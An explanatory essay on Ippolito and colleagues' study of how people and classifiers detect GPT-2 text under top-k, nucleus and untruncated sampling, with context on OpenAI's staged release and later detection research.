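# Ippolito et al. (2020) on detecting GPT-2 text: why text that fools people is easier for machines to detect

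## How GPT-2 chooses its words, and why its staged release made detection a research question

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2020), Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues tested how well people and trained classifiers could distinguish human writing from the output of GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. They compared three rules for choosing the model's words. One rule, top-k sampling, produced the text that was hardest for people to recognise as machine-made and easiest for the classifiers.

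GPT-2 is a language model: a program that gives a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To get text out of such a model, a user also needs a decoding strategy, which is the rule for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the text, computes new probabilities and chooses again, until the passage reaches a set length or the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

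P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

### Three ways to draw the next word

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into the", and the model divides all its probability among six words. (GPT-2 divides it among tens of thousands of tokens.)

| Candidate | Untruncated sampling | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.40 | 0.615 | 0.50 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.385 | 0.3125 |
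| pot | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| sink | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| thermos | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| saucer | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Untruncated sampling draws from the full distribution, so "saucer" turns up about once in 25 draws. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, these are "cup" and "mug", which have a combined probability of 0.65; dividing each probability by 0.65 makes the two add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least p. With p = 0.8, "cup" and "mug" are not enough, so the group also includes "pot", which brings the total to exactly 0.80. Dividing each probability by 0.80 gives the figures in the last column.

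Top-k sampling always keeps the same number of words, while the number nucleus sampling keeps depends on how the probability is spread among them. If "cup" alone held 0.90, nucleus sampling at p = 0.8 would keep only "cup", while top-k with k = 2 would still keep a second word. If all six words were equally likely, nucleus sampling would keep five and top-k would keep two. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) to avoid the problems of a fixed k. They argued that a small k makes text bland where many words would fit, while a large k lets in unsuitable words where only a few would fit, and rescaling then makes those words more likely than they were under the model. Ippolito and colleagues used k = 40 and p = 0.96 in their comparison.

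Truncating GPT-2's distribution helps because sampling from all of it can produce incoherent text. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 a prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, untruncated sampling produced text about "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge." Beam search, which looks for the continuation with the highest total probability, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Holtzman and colleagues traced the incoherence of untruncated sampling to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, to which the model gives too much probability in total. The risk builds up over a passage. If the tail holds 4% of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens will contain eight tail tokens on average, and each becomes part of the context for what follows.

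They also measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under a model. Untruncated output had higher perplexity than human text, while top-k output had lower perplexity, meaning it was too predictable. Nucleus sampling could come close to the human level if the user tuned p. A reader will hardly notice that a paragraph is somewhat too predictable on average, but a program with access to a language model can measure it.

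### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on WebText, the text of some 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included sample passages made with top-k sampling. Unusually, the company published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (124M), and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It feared that others would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate people, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped the delay would allow time to discuss publication norms.

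In May 2019 OpenAI released the 355M version under a policy it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the effects. At the time, it still listed the two smaller models as 117M and 345M. It judged the misuse risk of this version substantially lower than that of the full model, and thought many others could already train something similar. More important for detection research, it also published a subset of WebText and a dataset of outputs from all four model sizes, with and without top-k truncation, with about 250,000 samples for each combination, so researchers outside the company could study text from models they could not run.

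The 774M version followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its partners at Cornell University had also found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the GPT-2 samples. The full model came out on 5 November 2019, and The Next Web covered it that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI said that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774M version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10) and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also said that it wanted to complete a test case of staged release, even though other groups had released larger models since August, and that the code and weights would help people detect GPT-2's output.

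OpenAI had already discussed detection in its August announcement, writing that a detector in actual use might need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Its research put existing methods in the low to mid 90s, and lower still when someone had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on texts of a particular kind). High accuracy matters because even a small error rate produces many false alarms when most of the text is human-written. On a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-generated, a detector that labels 95% of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 machine posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 990 human posts alongside 9,990 machine posts, and at 99.99% it would flag only 99 human posts.

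### Detection tools in 2019

With the May dataset OpenAI published a deliberately simple detector, the work of Clark, Radford and Wu. It counts single words and two-word sequences, gives less weight to those that are common everywhere, and fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to the weighted counts. Its accuracy depended heavily on the decoding strategy:

| GPT-2 version | Untruncated output | Top-k output, k = 40 |
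|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 74.3% | 92.7% |

At every model size, top-k text was easier to detect than untruncated text, by 6 to 18 percentage points. As the model grew, untruncated text became much harder to detect, but top-k text became only a little harder. Clark and colleagues attribute part of the gap to truncated text having too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. This fits how top-k sampling works, since any particular name is rarely among the 40 most likely next tokens, while "he" or "it" often is.

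They also tried computing the total probability of a text under GPT-2 and applying a cut-off. This did worse than word counting, reaching 81.8% on top-k text. As Holtzman and colleagues had seen with perplexity, untruncated output was less probable than real text, while top-k output was more probable. A cut-off that flags improbable text as machine-written therefore suits untruncated output but fails on top-k output.

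By the spring of 2019, Clark and colleagues had publicly shown that top-k sampling makes text easier for a machine to detect, at least for a detector that counts words. They had not tested human readers, so this was only half of the result that Ippolito and colleagues later reported.

A tool from Harvard and IBM set out to help those readers directly. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, started from the assumption that text generators pick too many likely words. Their program runs a text through a language model and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Generated text comes out mostly green and yellow. Human text has more red and purple in it; in their samples people used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generators did. A classifier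 that saw only the share of words in each colour band reached an AUC of 0.87, against 0.63 for one that saw the words themselves. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Gehrmann and colleagues then tested the colours on 35 students in a university course on language processing, none of whom had trained for the task. Each student judged five texts without colours and, after a short tutorial, five with them, under a 90-second time limit. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Three of every five texts were machine-made, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%, more than the students managed without colours. Some of the gain may also reflect practice, since the coloured texts always came second. The GPT-2 passages in the test all came from a low temperature setting, which shifts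 probability towards the likely words before each word is drawn, and the tool was designed to reveal the resulting excess of likely words.

Gehrmann and colleagues wrote that a forger could defeat GLTR's colours by forcing the model to choose unlikely words from the tail of its distribution, but that the text would lose coherence and might then fool fewer people. Ippolito and colleagues later measured a similar trade-off. *GLTR* mentions it only in a remark about future work and does not test it.

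The most powerful detector of that year was also a generator. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that writes a news article from a headline, date, author and web domain. They then trained it as a detector on 5,000 human and 5,000 Grover articles. It labelled 92% of articles correctly, against 73% for the best other detectors, by the paper's summary figure. Part of that lead came from size, since that Grover detector had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had at most 355 million. Grover still led when detectors of 355 million parameters were tested against the largest generator, scoring 79.5% against 70.1% for GPT-2 and 68.0% for BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a detector does best when it models language in the same way as the generator.

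Zellers and colleagues argue that sampling leaves detectable traces with or without truncation. A language model learns only from human text, never from its own output, so when it samples without truncation, small mistakes accumulate in the context and the output drifts further from human language as the article goes on. Perplexity under Grover rose with length, consistent with this drift. Truncation limits the drift but leaves a different trace. With nucleus sampling at threshold p, every token comes from the top share p of the model's probability distribution. If human word choices followed the model's probabilities, a human text of n tokens would have probability pⁿ of staying inside that share. For p = 0.96 and 200 tokens, that is about 3 in 10,000. A long text without a single word from the tail is therefore almost certainly machine-made, provided the detector can tell where the tail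 begins. Zellers and colleagues suspected that BERT did worse because it puts that boundary in a different place.

Light and heavy truncation leave different traces, so detection should be hardest somewhere in between. For Grover's articles, the hardest range was roughly p = 0.94 to p = 0.98, depending on the detector. Ippolito and colleagues chose p = 0.96 for GPT-2, which is in the middle of that range. Zellers and colleagues also mention early trials in which nucleus sampling gave better and less detectable articles than top-k. When they asked people to rate Grover's articles, its rewritten propaganda seemed more trustworthy than the human original (2.42 against 2.19 out of 3). But they used p = 0.96 for all the Grover articles in that study, so nobody could tell from the ratings how the decoding strategy affects human judgement.

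### The dispute over releasing generators

If a model is the best detector of its own text, withholding it also deprives researchers of the best defence. Rowan Zellers made this case in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). He argued that such prototypes posed limited danger, because propagandists need close control over content and would still have to do much of the work by hand. He added that replicating the largest Grover would cost only about $35,000, and that researchers needed the weights to study defences. His team published the smaller models and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied, then later released it to everyone. Vanya Cohen, who had rebuilt GPT-2 after finishing a master's degree at Brown University, argued similarly in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding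 the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

OpenAI worried that publishing a model also helps forgers, who can fine-tune it or generate many drafts and keep those that a detector misses. It raised the same concern about publishing detectors in November, when it released one of its own. In practice, both camps published small models first and shared large ones with selected researchers. They disagreed about how much a defender loses without the largest model, and the evidence from Grover is less one-sided than the 92% suggests. With no examples from the largest Grover and no help from smaller versions, a detector's accuracy stayed near 50%. Using 16 to 256 examples from the largest model, supplemented with articles from the next smaller one, raised accuracy to about 78%, and it approached 92% as more of the training articles came from the largest model. A defender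 can therefore build a fairly accurate detector from samples of a generator's output, which OpenAI had supplied in May without releasing the generator.

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was still in dispute in 2025. That year the company's *How we think about safety and alignment* described its treatment of the model as "outsized caution" and attributed it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had taken part in the release decisions, rejected this account, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that none of the caution had rested on such a belief, and that releasing the model in steps, with lessons shared at each, was already the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends.

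### The paper's place in these events

Ippolito and colleagues first posted their study, then titled "Human and Automatic Detection of Generated Text", on 2 November 2019, three days before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. In May 2020 they revised it and changed the title to state their finding. They presented it on 6 July 2020 at the online annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference in the field. The staged release provided both the GPT-2 model that generated their machine text and the WebText pages they used as human text.

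## How well machines detected the text, and what gave it away

In *Human and Automatic Detection of Generated Text*, the first version of their paper, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) generated all the machine text with the 774M version of GPT-2, and they report that smaller versions showed similar trends. For each of the three decoding strategies, they paired 250,000 generated excerpts with 250,000 from WebText for training, and set aside 5,000 of each kind for validation and another 5,000 of each for testing. Because GPT-2 sometimes ends a text early, they dropped excerpts shorter than 192 tokens. This left 201,344 human excerpts for training and between about 208,000 and 219,000 generated ones for each setting.

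Ippolito et al. made each generated set twice, once with no prompt and once with a single token of human text as the prompt. In the second version, every generated excerpt began with the same token as a human one. They avoided longer prompts because a detector might then judge how well the text followed its prompt rather than how human it looked. They cut the excerpts to ten lengths, from 2 to 192 tokens. Three strategies, two kinds of priming and ten lengths made sixty datasets, and they trained a separate copy of BERT-Large on each to label excerpts as human or machine-generated.

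At 192 tokens, or roughly 130 words, they compared BERT with four simpler detectors:

- Word counts: count how often each of the 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary occurs, and fit a logistic regression to the counts.
- Four rank bins: GLTR's method, with a logistic regression fitted to the number of tokens in each of four bands of GPT-2's ranking.
- Fifty rank bins: the same, with each bin covering 1,000 ranks.
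- Total probability: compute the probability of the excerpt under GPT-2 and check whether it lies closer to the average for machine text or for human text.

The results for text with one token of priming were as follows, with accuracy first and AUC in brackets:

| Detector | Top-k, k = 40 | Nucleus, p = 0.96 | Untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.88 (0.99) | 0.81 (0.89) | 0.79 (0.92) |
| Word counts | 0.79 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.65) | 0.59 (0.62) |
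| Four rank bins | 0.52 (0.52) | 0.53 (0.56) | 0.53 (0.55) |
| Fifty rank bins | 0.69 (0.76) | 0.54 (0.56) | 0.54 (0.55) |
| Total probability | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Top-k text was the easiest to detect with both BERT and word counts. Each test set held about 8,200 excerpts, so the random choice of excerpts could shift accuracy by about one percentage point. Accuracy also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about one point or less across five detectors that Ippolito and colleagues trained on a mixture of all three strategies. BERT's accuracy on top-k text was at least seven points higher than on the other two kinds, which is far more than either source of variation would explain. Its two-point difference between nucleus and untruncated text is too small to show which is harder to detect.

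### Why an AUC of 0.99 went with an accuracy of 88%

AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the texts, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off score above which it labels a text as machine-generated. If every top-k text scored above 0.95 and every human text scored between 0.3 and 0.9, the ranking would be perfect and the AUC would be 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 would still mislabel many human texts.

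BERT's cut-off for top-k text had this fault. About half the test texts were machine-generated, so a well-placed cut-off should flag about half of them. In the 2019 version, the detector trained on top-k text gave an average probability of 0.634 that a text was machine-generated, and its accuracy was 87.6%. Reading the average as the share of texts flagged, and writing t for the share of top-k texts flagged and f for the share of human texts flagged, gives two equations:

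(t + f) / 2 = 0.634

(t + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.876

Solving gives t ≈ 1.01 and f ≈ 0.26. A share can't exceed 1, and t does so slightly because the calculation treats the classes as exactly equal and the scores as all-or-nothing. The detector caught nearly all the top-k text but also flagged about a quarter of the human text. A higher cut-off would have removed most of these false alarms. If the scores for each kind of text followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 would allow an accuracy of about 95%. Top-k text was therefore more detectable than the published 88% suggests.

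### Common words, length and priming

Ippolito and colleagues attribute the result to word frequency. Top-k sampling put up to 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, whereas human text and the other two strategies needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. A classifier can learn this difference without understanding the text. They also cite See and colleagues, who found that k had to be about 1,000 before the smallest GPT-2 used rare words as often as people do.

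The 80% result is weak support for a skew across whole passages. The caption of the figure it comes from limits it to the first token generated in each excerpt, although the paper's text presents it as a property of top-k writing in general. The first token is a special case, especially without priming, when GPT-2 always chooses it from the same 40 tokens. The word-count detector provides better evidence. It used all 192 tokens without their order, and reached 79% accuracy on primed top-k text against 60% on nucleus text.

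Longer excerpts were easier to detect for every sampling strategy, but detectors needed much less text for top-k. With one token of priming, accuracy on top-k text passed 80% at 16 tokens. Accuracy on nucleus and untruncated text was about 55% at 2 tokens and reached about 81% only at 192.

Without priming, BERT identified top-k text with nearly 90% accuracy from just 2 tokens, mostly because the first machine-generated token always came from the same list of 40. A detector that flagged every excerpt starting with one of those 40 tokens would catch all the machine text, and would be 90% accurate if one in five human excerpts also started with one of them. Priming with a single token cut BERT's accuracy at this length to about 65%. Each machine excerpt then shared its first token with a human one, so that token didn't help distinguish them, and BERT had only about one generated token to judge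 by.

The same one-token prompt lowered accuracy on 192-token top-k text by six points. Ippolito and colleagues expected longer prompts to make top-k text even harder to detect, because a prompt widens the range of words that can follow, but they did not test this. Priming had much less effect on nucleus and untruncated text, because both strategies already choose from long lists. At the first step without priming, nucleus sampling had 3,075 candidates, and at later steps it had well over 500 on average.

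### Detectors that do not know the sender's settings

In all the results so far, BERT was tested on the decoding strategy it had trained on. A website that screens its posts does not know which settings a sender used, so Ippolito and colleagues also tested each detector on the other strategies. The 2020 version of the paper gives these accuracies at 192 tokens, in per cent; the 2019 figures are all within 2.5 points of them, and do not include the mixture:

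| Trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1 | 57.1 | 43.8 |
| Nucleus | 79.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Untruncated | 47.8 | 63.7 | 81.7 |
| Mixture of all three | 88.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 |

The detector trained on top-k text had the best score on top-k text but did worse than chance on untruncated text. The detector trained on nucleus text transferred best, scoring at least 78% on all three strategies. Its average was 79.6%, slightly above the 78.4% for the detector trained on the mixture.

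An accuracy near 50% can hide very lopsided errors. Applying the two equations above to each pair of 2019 figures gives the approximate share of each kind of text that a detector flagged as machine-generated:

| Trained on | Human text flagged | Top-k flagged | Nucleus flagged | Untruncated flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 26% | 100% | 41% | 11% |
| Nucleus | 18% | 75% | 80% | 74% |
| Untruncated | 4.5% | 1.5% | 29% | 63% |

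Every test used the same human texts, so each detector's false positive rate should be the same whichever machine text it was tested on. The three calculated rates for each detector do agree, to within 0.2 points. They contradict a caption in the 2019 version, which states that the top-k detector's errors were mostly machine text labelled as human and the untruncated detector's were mostly human text labelled as machine. The caption probably has the two kinds of error reversed.

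The detector trained on untruncated text caught only 1.5% of top-k text, while wrongly flagging 4.5% of human text. It had learned to associate odd words with machines, but top-k sampling produces hardly any odd words, fewer than people use. The detector trained on top-k text had the opposite problem and flagged human text more than twice as often as untruncated machine text. A sender who knew how a website had trained its detector could therefore evade it by changing one setting. Training on nucleus text removes most of this weakness, but in this experiment that detector still flagged about one human text in six, which is far too many for a site where most posts are human-written.

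### What someone who holds the model can detect

BERT had to learn the traces of truncation from examples. Someone with a copy of the generator can check directly whether a text contains any token that the decoding strategy would have removed. For example, top-k sampling with k = 40 never produces a token that the model ranks 41st or lower, but human text will contain such a token if it is long enough.

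How soon depends on the length of the text and on how much probability the strategy removes at each step. On the assumption Zellers and colleagues used, that human word choices follow the model's probabilities, a human text avoids every removed token with these probabilities (4% corresponds to nucleus sampling at p = 0.96):

| Length in tokens | 4% removed per step | 2% removed per step |
|---|---|---|
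| 16 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 192 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The last row is 0.96¹⁹² and 0.98¹⁹². A rule that flags every text without a token that truncation would have removed would catch all the truncated text at 192 tokens. It would wrongly flag 4 human texts in 10,000 if the strategy removed 4%, or 2 in 100 if it removed only 2%. These error rates are lower if the removed share varies from step to step around the same average. The rule works even with a perfect language model, because truncation itself makes the output differ from human writing. It cannot work on untruncated text, where any detector has to rely on the model's own mistakes.

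The rule is fragile in practice. Applying it requires the exact model, the sampling setting and the prompt, since the prompt affects how the model ranks every token. If a person changes one word, the text may contain a token that the sampling setting would have removed, and so pass as human. BERT needed none of this information, but it reached only 81% accuracy on nucleus-sampled text, which someone with the model could in principle identify almost perfectly.

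Later researchers measured a softer version of the test, which scores a text by the average probability or rank of its tokens and so tolerates a few exceptions. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, used such scores as baselines for their own method, which compares a passage's probability with that of slightly reworded versions. They tested text from five models, from the 1.5B GPT-2 to one with 20 billion parameters, against human news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. Both kinds of truncation made detection easier on average. They point out that truncation removes improbable tokens and so raises the average probability of what remains. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, repeated these comparisons with a faster method, which compares each token with the alternatives the model might have chosen. They obtained these AUCs, averaged over the same five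 models and three kinds of text:

| Decoding strategy | Average probability | Average log rank | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untruncated | 0.868 | 0.899 | 0.955 | 0.989 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.895 | 0.925 | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.965 | 0.998 |

Tighter truncation raised the scores further. With average probability, AUC rose to 0.923 at k = 30 and to 0.967 at p = 0.90. These results confirm that truncation leaves a trace, but Ippolito and colleagues found a different order among the strategies. Here, every method in the table detected nucleus text more easily than top-k text. This is probably because a fixed k of 40 keeps some very improbable tokens when the model assigns almost all the probability to one word, and each of these tokens lowers the average sharply. Nucleus sampling removes them. The strategy that is easiest to detect therefore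 depends on whether a detector uses word frequencies or the model's probabilities.

### Rank scores that are too low

The same reasoning raises a doubt about one row of the 2019 results. Ippolito and colleagues ranked tokens with the same GPT-2 model that had generated the text. They describe GLTR's four bins as top 1, top 5, top 100 and everything above 100, whereas Gehrmann and colleagues set the boundaries at 10, 100 and 1,000. Both sets have a boundary at 100, and top-k text with k = 40 should have no tokens ranked above it, apart from a stray one where an excerpt was cut or split differently. Human text should have some. If 1% of human tokens ranked above 100, only 14.5% of 192-token human texts would contain none, and a detector that flagged texts without such tokens would be about 93% accurate. The published accuracy is 52%. This simple rule would do that badly only if people used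 a token ranked above 100 about once in 4,700 tokens.

Ippolito and colleagues noticed that their scores were far below the AUC of 0.87 reported for GLTR, and attributed the gap to the human text. Theirs came from the same distribution as GPT-2's training data, while Gehrmann and colleagues had used children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles, which should be harder for GPT-2 to predict. The choice of human text does matter. In DetectGPT's tests on news, even untruncated GPT-2 output was usually more probable than human writing (AUC 0.86), while Clark and colleagues had found it less probable on WebText. But that choice cannot explain the top-k result, because the bins above rank 100 should be empty for top-k text whatever it is compared with, and people writing for the web also use words outside a model's top 100.

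In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020) fitted a logistic regression to token ranks, grouped into four bins, using the GPT-2 samples and WebText pages that OpenAI had published. They reached 75% accuracy, although half of their machine text was sampled without truncation. Three-quarters of the machine text came from smaller GPT-2 versions than the 1.5B model they used for ranking, so even the top-k samples could contain tokens outside that model's top 100. Their task should therefore have been harder than the one on which Ippolito and colleagues reported 52%, except that their texts were longer, which would have helped.

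The total-probability detector also scored low on top-k text, at 61%. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reached 83% to 85% with a cut-off on total probability when separating WebText from the 1.5B model's output. Their model was larger and their texts were longer, so some of the gap is expected. In DetectGPT's tests at k = 40, average probability under GPT-2 gave an AUC of 0.89 on news, 0.93 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.97 on stories, and average log rank gave 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98. Those human texts were not from WebText, so the training-data explanation could account for part of this difference.

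The results for the word-count detector, by contrast, agree well with OpenAI's earlier figures. Clark and colleagues noted that their detector was about 15 points less accurate on texts of 500 characters. Subtracting 15 points from their results for the 774M model gives about 79% on top-k text and 62% on untruncated text, close to the 79% and 59% that Ippolito and colleagues found at 192 tokens. The data therefore look sound, and the problem seems limited to the detectors that rely on GPT-2's ranks and probabilities. A fault in computing the ranks would produce scores near chance, but that explanation is only a guess. Mitchell and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both cite the paper without discussing the discrepancy, which remains unexplained.

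BERT's results do not depend on the answer, because BERT used only the text, not GPT-2's rankings. But the low scores do undermine a broader conclusion by Ippolito and colleagues, who took BERT's large lead as a sign that detection probably requires a complex understanding of word sequences. For top-k text, anyone with the generator should be able to do better than BERT by checking whether every token is among the model's 40 most likely choices.

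## How well people detected the text, and how firm the trade-off is

To test human detection, Ippolito and colleagues used 150 excerpts from WebText and 50 machine-generated excerpts from each decoding strategy, with all the machine text primed with one token. Readers first saw 16 tokens, about a line of text, and rated the excerpt as definitely human-written, possibly human-written, possibly machine-generated or definitely machine-generated. The excerpt then grew to 32, 64, 128 and 192 tokens, and readers could change their answer at each step. After the last step, they learned whether they had been right.

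The first readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers judged each excerpt, for a total of 900 judgments. Their accuracy stayed near 50% even on full-length excerpts, and over 70% of their "definitely" answers were "human", although half the texts came from GPT-2. Inattention can explain only part of this, because one question in ten contained a sentence telling the reader which answer to choose, and the workers followed it 83% of the time.

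Ippolito and colleagues then repeated the test with 22 university students, whom they call expert raters. The students prepared only by going through ten examples as a group, four written by humans and six by machines. They made 475 judgments and were right 71.4% of the time on 192-token excerpts. The examples may not fully explain their accuracy, because the students also paid closer attention than the workers, passing 91.8% of the same checks.

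The students tended to assume a human author until something changed their minds. At 16 tokens, "possibly human" was by far their most common answer, and they needed much more text to settle on "machine" than on "human". By 192 tokens, they settled on "machine" and "human" about equally often.

The paper reports that its best raters reached 85% accuracy or higher, and treats this as evidence that people can do very well at the task. But nobody who judged more than 14 excerpts scored above 85%. Among the ten students who judged at least 25, accuracy ranged from 58% to 85%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With so few excerpts each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points among people of equal skill. The students probably differed in skill, but by less than their scores did.

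Two students who judged the same excerpt agreed only 59% of the time on average. This is the expected rate if each was right 71.4% of the time and their errors were independent (0.714² + 0.286² ≈ 0.59). The errors therefore hardly clustered on particular excerpts, so a majority vote would have been more accurate than a single student. The majority of five independent readers with this accuracy would be right about 85% of the time.

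### Results by decoding strategy

To score the students on each strategy, Ippolito and colleagues paired every judgment of a machine text with a randomly chosen judgment of a human one, so that guessing would again give 50%. These are the accuracies at 192 tokens, next to those of BERT:

| Reader or detector | Top-k | Nucleus | Untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT, trained on the same strategy | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
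| BERT, trained on all three | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for both kinds of detector. The students' final verdicts were evenly split between human and machine, so they must have been about as accurate on human text as on machine text, or roughly 71%. Assuming that accuracy on human text, they correctly identified about 57% of the top-k texts, 71% of the untruncated texts and 83% of the nucleus texts.

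According to the abstract of the 2020 version, excerpts of several sentences can fool expert raters over 30% of the time, but the overall error rate at full length was 28.6%. Only top-k text had an error rate above 30%, at 36%.

Ippolito and colleagues explain the reversal by what readers and classifiers each notice. A model restricted to likely words seldom makes the word errors that readers catch, but it overuses common words, which classifiers detect and readers miss. Two passages in the paper illustrate the difference. One, made with nucleus sampling, describes Atlanta's rise to become "the finance and information hub of the nation's capital". Students recognised it as machine-made, presumably because Atlanta is far from Washington, but BERT classified it as human-written. The other, a top-k passage about art schools, fooled the students but not BERT. It contains no mistake as plain as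 the one about Atlanta, but it is bland and uses the phrase "art education" five times. Ippolito and colleagues chose these passages because students and detectors disagreed about them, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how often it applies.

The 2019 version states the trade-off cautiously. The methods of the time could generate text that was difficult for people or for automatic detectors to detect, "but not necessarily both".

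### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for the trade-off comes almost entirely from top-k sampling, which produced the text that was hardest for people to detect and easiest for machines. With only three settings, the same setting would be both one time in three by chance, even if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated. The other two settings do not clearly follow the pattern. The students detected nucleus text more easily than untruncated text. For BERT, nucleus text was harder to detect than untruncated text by AUC, as a trade-off would predict, but easier by accuracy.

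The human scores are also imprecise. The students made 75 judgments of top-k texts, 74 of nucleus texts and 87 of untruncated texts. Including the paired human texts doubles these counts, so the standard error is roughly √(0.64 × 0.36 / 150) ≈ 0.039 for the top-k score and about 0.035 for each of the others. The gap of 0.13 between top-k and nucleus text is about 2.5 times its standard error, and the gap of 0.07 between top-k and untruncated text is about 1.3 times. Researchers usually want at least two. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the same students and excerpts appear repeatedly. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that top-k text is harder for people to detect than nucleus text, but only weak evidence that it is harder to detect than untruncated text.

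A later experiment with far more data filled this gap. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Real or Fake Text?*, studied a game in which a passage of ten sentences begins with human writing and usually switches to machine text at some point. The player sees one sentence at a time and stops when the machine text seems to have begun. Stopping at the right sentence earns five points, each sentence of delay costs a point, and stopping too early earns nothing. For part of the study they varied the nucleus threshold of the 1.5B GPT-2, from p = 1.0, which is untruncated sampling, down to p = 0, which always picks the most likely token. The average scores were:

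| Kind of text | p = 0 | p = 0.4 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.48 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| News | 1.68 | 1.79 | 2.20 |

These figures come from about 5,200 rounds. Players scored highest on untruncated text, beating their scores on p = 0.4 text by nearly seven standard errors for stories and about five for news, again without allowing for repeated players. In a smaller second round of testing, which included the larger GPT-3, untruncated text again had the highest score in all four comparisons, though mostly by less than the margin of error. Heavy truncation makes text harder for people to recognise as machine-written. Ippolito and colleagues used p = 0.96, which removes very little by comparison, and suggested that p might have to be much lower before readers noticed a difference.

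Ippolito et al. also state that detectors beat people on every decoding strategy and at every length. This result depends partly on unequal preparation. BERT had about 400,000 training excerpts for each strategy, while the students had seen ten examples and judged all three strategies mixed together. The detector trained on the mixture had a task closer to the students'. It did about as well as they did on nucleus and untruncated text, and much better only on top-k text.

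Ippolito and colleagues tested only English text from one model. They call for more work on other values of k and p, and on how education, comfort with English and longer training affect how well readers detect generated text.

### Which readers can learn to detect machine text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to judge five texts each, using the same four answers. The texts were stories, local news and recipes, written by people, the 1.5B GPT-2 or the 175B GPT-3. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from GPT-3. They judged about two-thirds of the texts in the GPT-3 test to be human. Short training did little to help people detect the stronger model's text.

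Clark, August and colleagues then gave new groups of workers one of three short trainings. Written instructions raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 52%, three worked examples to 55%, and three pairs of human and machine texts to 53%. Only the gain from the worked examples was statistically significant, and only when all kinds of text were combined. Untrained workers mostly explained their answers by spelling, grammar and style, and often cited the same feature as evidence of both human and machine authorship. After the worked examples, the share of comments about content doubled to 50%, but accuracy rose only slightly.

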